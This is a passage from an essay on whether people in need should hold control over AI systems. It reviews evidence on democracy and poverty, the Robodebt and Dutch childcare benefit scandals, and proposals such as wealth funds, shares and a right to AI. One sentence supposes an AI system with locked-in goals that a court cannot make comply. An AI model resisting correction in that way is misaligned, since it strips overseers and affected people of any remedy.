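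Democracies spend more on health and education, but Ross suggests that much of this money goes to middle-income people, whose votes decide elections. For example, a shopkeeper might switch from a private doctor to a free city clinic. This would save the shopkeeper money but wouldn't prevent any child deaths. It would also explain why Fujiwara found an effect where Ross did not. Brazil was already a democracy, and the voting machines added votes mainly from the poor. A change that gives everyone the vote at once may shift power to the middle and leave the poorest tenth no better off.

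Other researchers have disputed Ross's result. *Democracy is good for the poor* (Martel García, 2014), a replication of Ross's study, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Democracy and Human Development*, Gerring, Thacker and Alfaro (2012) agreed with Ross that a country's present form of government has no robust relationship with later infant mortality, but found that its democratic experience over many decades does. Gerring, Knutsen and Maguire supported this finding in *Democracy and human development*, using data from 1900 to 2012. Ross had already tried counting each country's years of democracy since 1900 and found no relationship, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in data and methods.

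Research on poverty itself is just as divided, sometimes within one paper. *The Poverty Effect of Democratization* (Dörffel and Freytag, 2021) covers about 140 countries from 1980 to 2018. One method, which adjusts for past poverty, income and inequality, showed no significant effect of democracy. A more flexible method, which lets the effect vary over time, showed poverty rates 11 to 14 per cent lower in the first five years after a country became democratic. A poverty rate of 30 per cent, for example, would fall to about 26 per cent.

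The evidence on health is better. Besley and Kudamatsu (2006) found a strong correlation between democracy and life expectancy, especially in the 1960s and 1970s. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, compared siblings in Africa and found that democratisation narrowed the gap in infant survival between more and less vulnerable groups. Comparing siblings is useful because they share most of the background that differs between rich and poor households. Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Economic, Human Development, and Climate Impacts of Democracy*, reviewed research published since 2010 and concluded that democracy improves population health and economic growth, but that findings on poverty and inequality are mixed or null.

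Voting may do more to get clinics built than to narrow income gaps. A vaccination campaign protects the middle class as well as the poor, while a cash transfer to the poor costs the middle class money. These studies may also have missed effects on poverty, because few countries change their form of government in any decade and many keep unreliable records of incomes.

The research on state violence that Christiano relies on has firmer findings. In *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, he claims that partial democracies, like dictatorships, fail to protect people from such violence. The political scientists Christian Davenport and David Armstrong likewise found that small moves towards democracy did not reduce state repression, and that it fell only in countries that were already quite democratic. If influence over AI works similarly, giving people a little of it might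 barely protect them.

### Poverty under governments that people do not control

Very large numbers of people can escape poverty without competitive national elections. In China, which has none, nearly 800 million people have left extreme poverty since the late 1970s, by the World Bank's count. No democracy has matched this in absolute numbers.

Some of them did gain control over their own work, though not over the state. Early in the reforms, the government let farming families decide what to grow on their plots and sell what was left after meeting a quota, and rural incomes rose quickly. The state also had good economic reasons to want healthy and literate workers, because its growth depended on factories that employed huge numbers of people.

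China had the same political system during the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and no independent newspaper could correct them. Sen has long argued that elections and a free press prevent famines, because rulers who never go hungry still fear losing office. China's record suggests that a government free of popular control can do far better than most democracies in one generation and far worse in another. The famine would count heavily under the priority view.

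Writers who warn of an intelligence curse point to oil states. Irwin and colleagues claim there is "abject poverty" in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but cite no poverty figures. Comparable official data on income poverty in the Gulf are scarce, and official health data contradict the claim. Ross reports that between 1970 and 2000 infant mortality fell by an average of 82 per cent in six oil-rich autocracies, against 43 per cent in all the others. He names Saudi Arabia and Oman among the dictatorships where poor people did comparatively well. The claim fits Venezuela better, since surveys by Venezuelan universities found most households in severe poverty after the economy collapsed. But Venezuela had held competitive elections for decades before the collapse, so it is an odd example of what happens to people without votes.

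Gulf governments are much less generous to foreign workers than to citizens, though foreign workers make up a large share of the region's residents and do much of its hardest work. They do worse than citizens with comfortable public jobs, partly because they have no right to stay. Citizenship seems to have protected people more than being needed for their labour did.

Citizens still depend on their rulers' decisions. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that keeps power makes such payments when it fears an uprising. Public employees had no vote when a royal decree cut their allowances in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, or when another restored them in 2017.

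Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, when it was already a prosperous democracy. Most of the state's oil revenue goes into a public fund, and parliament decides how much to spend each year under a rule meant to preserve the fund for later generations. Norwegians can vote out a government that spends the money badly, while Saudi citizens, who also receive a great deal from oil, have no regular way to defend what they receive. It is uncertain how much of Norway's success comes from this, because the country had capable officials and strong trade unions before it had oil. Its government also still taxes wages heavily, so it has never stopped needing its workers.

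### Two automated systems that harmed welfare claimants

Australia and the Netherlands are secure democracies, and both have used automated systems that seriously harmed people on low incomes. The Australian scheme, known as *Robodebt*, began in the mid-2010s. It compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, which the tax records did not show, so the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

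Suppose a woman truthfully reported no income during six months of unemployment, then found a job and earned A$13,000 by the end of the year. The system would average her earnings over the whole year, which comes to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. It would then flag her reports of no income as false and bill her unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from several years earlier.

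Hundreds of thousands of people received such bills. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so most of them had the same formal political power as anyone else, but the government that ran the scheme won the 2019 election. Some claimants appealed to a tribunal, and from 2017 several of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings nor applied them to anyone else. Deanna Amato, represented by a legal aid service, took her case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. This removed the scheme's legal basis. The government later agreed to repay about A$720 million and settled a class action. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, after a change of government.

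In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Parents had to pay a small part of their childcare costs. If they fell short by even a few hundred euros, or made a mistake in their paperwork, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros over several years. It also used a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model was only part of the problem, because officials' decisions and a harsh reading of the law left parents under suspicion with ruinous debts.

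Courts were slower to help here. The highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. By then a lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at two news organisations and two persistent members of parliament, one of them from a governing party, had exposed much of the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The prime minister's party came first again in the March 2021 election.

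These cases suggest that a vote is not enough to protect people in need. Benefit claimants were a minority, and many other voters liked the idea of catching cheats. Parents without Dutch citizenship could not vote in national elections. But the corrections depended on democratic institutions. Australia's government obeyed its courts, and Dutch members of parliament could demand documents that ministers would have preferred to withhold. Claimants in a dictatorship might have had no institution to hear the same complaints.

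Both corrections also came after people had lived with false debts for years. By then some Dutch families had broken up or lost their homes, and money could not undo all of that harm.

### What carries over to AI

The governments in all these studies needed people to work, pay taxes and, in some cases, fight. This limits what the studies can show about a world in which AI does most of the work. But Brazilian legislators seem to have raised health spending because illiterate voters could now affect who won elections, not because those voters might strike or refuse to pay tax. Politicians would still have that reason to help the poor if nobody needed poor people's labour.

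However, the studies assume that elections continue and that losers leave office. Rulers may respect elections partly because workers can shut down an economy and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If AI removed those constraints, the vote might protect the poor as well as it did in Brazil, but only until a government decided to ignore it. We can't estimate how likely that is by comparing Brazilian towns.

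The new voters also elected officials who controlled the services those voters needed. Brazilian states ran health programmes, and American towns could hire nurses. Even a large number of votes from poor people would not have the same effect if the legislature they elected had no authority over an AI company.

These results also do not support giving people in need more votes than others. The voting machines in Brazil and the suffrage laws in the United States brought people closer to an equal vote, and India's reserved seats match each group's share of the population. An extra vote could do less good than a first vote, or it could do more if it made the poor a majority. There is little real-world evidence either way, and the unequal votes at 412 Food Rescue favoured the staff over the people who needed the food.

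With AI, a remedy may also come too late. A court case ended Robodebt about three years after its national launch, and the Dutch parents waited much longer. Throughout, officials could still change the payment systems, and they had kept records that lawyers and journalists could eventually obtain. An AI system that controlled far more of people's lives could do more damage in three years. If its goals were locked in, a court that ruled in A's favour might have no way to make it comply.

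## Which forms of influence would protect people in need

Most Robodebt claimants could vote, but a lawsuit brought down the scheme. People can have the right to vote or the right to sue without having both, so asking whether need gives them "a share of control" over AI is too vague. A person in need could have at least six forms of influence, which protect her from different failures. Some of them give her little or no power over the AI system itself.

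| What she holds | What it protects her from | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An enforceable entitlement to a minimum | A controller who breaks a promise | Lawmakers repeal it, or courts enforce it weakly |
| A veto over changes to that minimum | Later amendment | Prices or needs change while the terms stay the same |
| Rights to audit and appeal | Ignorance of her needs, and hidden breaches | Few people appeal, and the controller ignores the findings |
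| A vote on the system's goals | Neglect in cases that no promise covers | Other voters outnumber her, or the controller ignores the result |
| Shares with voting rights | Broken promises and later amendment, if enough people keep their shares | She sells them, or someone else casts the votes |
| A personal entitlement to use AI | Other people's ignorance of her needs | The provider weakens or withdraws it |

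### A guaranteed minimum and a veto over changes to it

An enforceable entitlement fits the view that need gives people a claim only to good outcomes. It lets a person in need go to court for what she is owed, but gives her no power over what an AI system does for anyone else.

It also removes much of the danger in a broken promise. Without a guarantee, the promise of 90 units had to be at least 78 per cent reliable to be better for A than half the control. Suppose a court would guarantee her 30 units, enough to bring her from 10 to 40, if the controller broke the promise. With the logarithm as f, the promise is now better for her if

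p·ln 100 + (1 − p)·ln 40 > ln 60,

which means that p must be above about 0.44. So a guarantee of only a third of the promised amount makes a much less reliable promise worth taking, as long as the guarantee itself holds.

Courts sometimes give people less than an entitlement seems to offer. South Africa's constitution gives people a right of access to adequate housing. Irene Grootboom, who lived in a shack near Cape Town, won a case against the government in the Constitutional Court in 2000. The court required the state to have a reasonable programme for people in desperate need, but did not order it to build her a house. She was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

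Lawmakers can also cut a payment that people have come to rely on. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, but that vote was only advisory. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, reducing each payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld his veto the next year because the legislature had to approve the money for the dividend every year.

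If Alaskans had held a binding veto over cuts, they could have stopped him. Such a veto is about the narrowest power that would answer the instrumental argument. It should apply only to cuts, and recipients would have to use it jointly, perhaps by majority vote. If each recipient had a separate veto, one person could block a change that everyone else wanted.

A veto doesn't help when the harm comes from leaving the terms unchanged. If A has a right to $1,000 a year and prices rise by 3 per cent annually, her payment will buy only about $480 worth of today's goods after 25 years. Linking the payment to prices would fix that, but it would not get her a new medicine that the terms don't mention.

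It also matters who holds the veto. Governments sometimes keep a *golden share* in a company, which lets them block certain decisions without owning most of the stock. *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from CBS News, lists one in U.S. Steel that the American government announced in 2025. Later that year the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto. The workers there benefited, but the president could also have let the work stop.

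### Audits, appeals and votes on goals

An appeal lets a person use what she knows about her own life to challenge a decision about her. But it can help only people who appeal. The phone-data method in rural Togo missed 53 of every 100 poor people. If a fifth of them had appealed and half of those had won, only about five of those 53 would have received money. An auditor can look at everyone's cases together. If she found that the method missed families whose harvests had failed, officials could correct the method for all of them, including those who had never heard of the appeals process.

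Both rights depend on someone acting on the result. Australian officials, for example, kept sending Robodebt bills after tribunal members had rejected the method used to calculate them. Neither right gives people a say in the system's goals. *The Right to AI*, by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, distinguishes rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, which mostly help individuals correct particular outputs, from a "power right" to help choose a system's objectives and the risks it may take.

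A vote on goals is a right of the second kind. It is most useful in cases that nobody foresaw. If a drug that slows ageing appears and A's entitlement doesn't mention it, voters can instruct the system to provide it. People who want equal standing with those who run AI also have more reason to want a vote than a right of appeal, because someone can have the right to appeal to a king and still be his subject.

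But a majority can use the same vote to take away A's food. A country could protect the minimum from ordinary votes, as many constitutions protect basic rights, and let people vote on everything else. If a system produced 1,000 units and A needed 40, voters would decide how to use the other 960, perhaps with votes weighted by how much each person has at stake.

### Why people in need sell their shares

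Shares with voting rights seem better than any of these, because they give their owners income as well as control, and courts have experience protecting property. But owners can usually sell their shares, and people in need have the strongest reasons to sell.

Suppose everyone receives one share in an AI company, and each share pays $1,000 a year for ever. To someone who can borrow or invest at 5 per cent interest, the share is worth 1,000 ÷ 0.05, or $20,000. Now suppose a woman owes money at 60 per cent interest a year. If she sells her share for 1,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $1,700, and pays off that much of her debt, she saves $1,000 a year in interest, the same amount the share paid. Any higher price leaves her better off, and she might accept less if her child needs an operation this week. A rich buyer could therefore get her share for $2,000 even though he values it at $20,000.

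The vote that comes with the share hardly raises the price she would ask for it. Her vote is one among millions and will almost never decide anything, so she loses almost no protection by selling it. But if most people in need make the same sensible choice, a few buyers end up with control, and the sellers lose the protection that their votes gave them together.

Something like this happened in Russia. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and Russians collected about 144 million of them. A holder could bid for shares in state companies, put the voucher into an investment fund, or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, promised that each voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars. But inflation of about 2,500 per cent in 1992 destroyed most families' savings. By early 1993 dealers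 were buying vouchers for around 4,000 roubles, then worth less than $10. Surveys suggested that between a quarter and a third of people sold their vouchers.

The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on the programme, estimated that all of Russian industry was worth about $10 billion at voucher auction prices, far less than many individual American companies.

Poverty was only one cause of these prices. Buyers had little faith that Russian courts would protect outside shareholders, and at most firms the managers and workers had chosen a scheme that let them buy a majority of the shares cheaply. People who kept their stake often did badly too, since many of the investment funds collapsed or disappeared with their clients' vouchers. The largest oil fortunes came mainly from deals in 1995, when bankers lent the government money and ended up with big stakes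 in companies such as Yukos. But vouchers did not keep ownership widely spread for even a few years, and any scheme that hands out AI shares once and lets people trade them would face the same pressures.

A ban on sales can prevent this. In 1971 the US Congress settled land claims in Alaska partly by giving most Alaska Natives 100 shares each in new regional corporations. Shareholders elect the directors and receive dividends, but the law barred them from selling their shares for the first 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so.

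The ban on selling shares also has drawbacks. Several of the corporations came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s, and their owners couldn't sell their shares. A shareholder who needs an operation can't sell shares to pay for it. People born after 1971 received no shares of their own unless existing shareholders voted to include them. For AI, a government could instead give each person at birth a share that she could neither sell nor leave to anyone. Such a share would be like a vote that also paid an income. Lenders might still try to get around the rule by making her promise them her dividends, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such promises.

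### Universal high income and public wealth funds

The heads of AI companies mostly propose sharing income. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in April 2026 that the best answer to unemployment caused by AI is "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", as Straight Arrow News reported in *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you*. At the White House in late September, he was still predicting a universal high income, along with better healthcare for all, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets*.

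Under Musk's plan, a person in need would receive a cheque, but he did not say in the post how large it would be. The person could not enforce a claim to it until Congress passed a law, and a later Congress could repeal that law. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London's Policy Lab, objects that a very rich few would still own the chips, models and platforms, and that people who own so much rarely volunteer to give some of it up. She compares hoping that they will to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state.

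OpenAI's proposal goes a little further. In April 2026 the company called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The Decoder explains that the fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider economy. Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI. A stake in growth would not necessarily give a citizen a vote in any company, or even a right to a fixed payment. Tech Policy Press, in *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, complains that the fund would work through "vague mechanisms". OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

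The one reported figure is small. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to start a fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The company was worth about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Five per cent of that is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. An annual payout of 5 per cent of the fund would give each person about $6 a year. Other companies could add to the fund, but it would have to be far larger to meet anyone's needs.

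Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a trust fund that would hold shares in the largest AI companies. The published summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the companies' stock, payable in shares. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would come to $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. Because the trust would own the shares, no one could buy them cheaply from people in need.

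Individuals would still have less influence than descriptions of the bill suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund would give ordinary Americans voting rights, but according to the summary, seven commissioners would cast the votes. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. People in need could influence the commission only through elections in which they can already vote. With exactly half of a company's votes, the commissioners could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. Their five goals include worker welfare and public safety, but not priority for the worst-off. Some commissioners would represent interests such as labour and privacy, but none would specifically represent people in need.

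She would have no guaranteed dividend either. The fund would pay the Treasury, which could spend the money on direct payments or on services such as housing and health care. Those services might help someone who is ill more than $1,000, but other people would make that choice. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, so for now it matters mainly as a model.

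Vice President JD Vance says that President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, and he prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. CBS News cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, that the administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval. Those purchases gave people in need nothing they could claim, vote with or defend in court. Public ownership gives them more control over AI only if they have some control over the government.

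### A right to use AI

People could also receive AI itself instead of money. A poor farmer with her own capable system could use it to plan irrigation, interpret her child's symptoms or write an appeal against a benefit decision. She would direct it, so nobody else would have to work out what she needs. An income might not buy her this help, because the owner of a powerful system could refuse to sell access to it for safety reasons or to keep an advantage over competitors.

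OpenAI (2025) stated that access to AI should be a right. Outlook Business reports in *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* that the company's 2026 policy paper uses the phrase "right to AI" for affordable access to basic models for workers, schools, small businesses and underserved communities. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist set a more ambitious goal in *Built for broad benefit*, which is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" to use however they choose (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

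Altman has also suggested dividing up the world's AI output. Companies measure that output in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Straight Arrow News describes an example in which AI produces 20 quintillion tokens a year, 60 per cent of them go to the market as now, and everyone shares the rest equally. Each of the world's eight billion people would get a billion tokens. If a million tokens sold for a dollar, each person's share would be worth $1,000 a year.

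The same problem then arises again, because a hungry woman would sell her tokens. A government could ban the sale, but she could still use her account to do tasks for someone who paid her, and the government could detect this only by monitoring what everyone did with their AI.

Keeping her tokens may not help her much either. An irrigation plan is little use to a farmer with no water or money for pipes. If her landlord has a thousand times as much computing power, he may get better terms than she does in every negotiation. The company that runs her AI system decides what the system will and won't do, and could raise the price or switch her to a weaker model. Altman and Pachocki want power to be widely spread, and oppose a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability. A right of access would spread the ability to use AI, but each user would still depend on decisions the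 provider made for everyone.

For Mushkani and colleagues, a right to AI means that affected communities help decide what AI systems are for, through local AI councils, public audits and data infrastructure that communities run together. They divide public involvement in AI into four tiers. In the lowest, "consumer-based" tier, people use AI services and perhaps fill in a survey, but have no real input into decisions. OpenAI's right to affordable access would fit in that tier.

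A poor person would thus gain a role in decisions, but no income and no guarantee that others would listen. Her right would be no stronger than that of a rich neighbour affected by the same system. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that organisers often invite people to take part without giving them any power, which critics call "participation-washing". The council would therefore need authority over the system's operator, such as the power to suspend its contract with the town.

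Nobody has yet worked out these rights in enough detail to say what a court could enforce. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a grant for the European Centre for International Political Economy to design a practical "Right to AI" and compare it with employee ownership, social wealth funds and other ways of sharing assets (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*). The grant projects will report in 2027.

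### People in need outside the countries that build AI

The Sanders fund would pay people in America. The World Bank counts around 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, and nearly all of them live outside the United States. The $1,000 a year that each American would receive is close to what a person at that poverty line lives on. If the fund divided its yearly $350 billion among those 800 million people instead, each would get about $440. American politicians have little reason to propose this, because almost none of those people can vote in American elections.

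If people had votes in proportion to what they have at stake, a farmer in Malawi might have more say over an AI company than most Californians. No existing institution could give her that say. She can vote in Malawi, but her government would then have to bargain with foreign companies and governments that hardly need its consent.

Malawi could at least tax AI that people use there. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that the consumer's country would collect, even if the model ran in California. But poor countries use little AI, so the tax would raise little money. If the average person in a country of 20 million spent a dollar a year on AI, the 10 per cent rate that Irwin and colleagues use as an illustration would raise $2 million, or ten cents per person, and the companies might pass the cost on to local users. The proposal also relies on cloud computing firms to check how many tokens each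 AI company sells. Most advanced chips are in a few rich countries, whose governments could tell those firms not to cooperate.

Hertz proposes an International AI Dividend Fund. Countries would finance it with a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies, and it would pay the countries that automation hurts most. Those may not be the countries in greatest need. The Philippines could lose many call-centre jobs, while most Malawians work on small farms that AI might barely affect. A fund that compensated for lost jobs would then send more money to the Philippines than to Malawi, where people were already much poorer.

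Voluntary transfers have a discouraging record. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and most have never met it. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015, then cut its aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its main aid agency that July, which interrupted treatment for clinic patients who had no say in these decisions. Sharing a new technology has also gone badly. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its first billion only in January 2022, after rich countries had bought much of the early supply.

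Treaties may work better when poor countries have something to trade. Under the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025, manufacturers would get access to samples of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would set aside a fifth of the vaccines and medicines they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. When countries adopted the agreement, they had not yet settled the detailed rules. For AI, poor countries might offer minerals, sites for data centres or support in international bodies. Malawi has less to offer than Indonesia or Brazil, so this kind of bargaining could leave out the poorest countries.

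AI companies have said more about the rest of the world than they have committed to doing for it. In its policy paper, OpenAI focuses on the United States but says that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder notes. OpenAI is also funding the Windfall Trust, an independent organisation, to set up a working group on how countries can prepare together for AI's economic effects. The personal AGI for everyone on Earth would reach people in Malawi only if they had phones and electricity, and it would last only as long as the company wanted to provide it and the American government allowed it.

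Foreign aid would be harder to withdraw if donors handed over assets instead of making yearly payments. Suppose AI companies or their governments gave shares to an international fund that could not sell them, and the fund sent the dividends straight to poor people's phones, as Togo's Novissi program did with cash aid. No foreign parliament would have to approve the money each year, and recipients could sue the fund if it failed to pay. The fund's trustees could also vote the shares on the recipients' behalf. But the companies would still operate under American or Chinese law, and if either government seized the shares, recipients could not use a vote to punish it.
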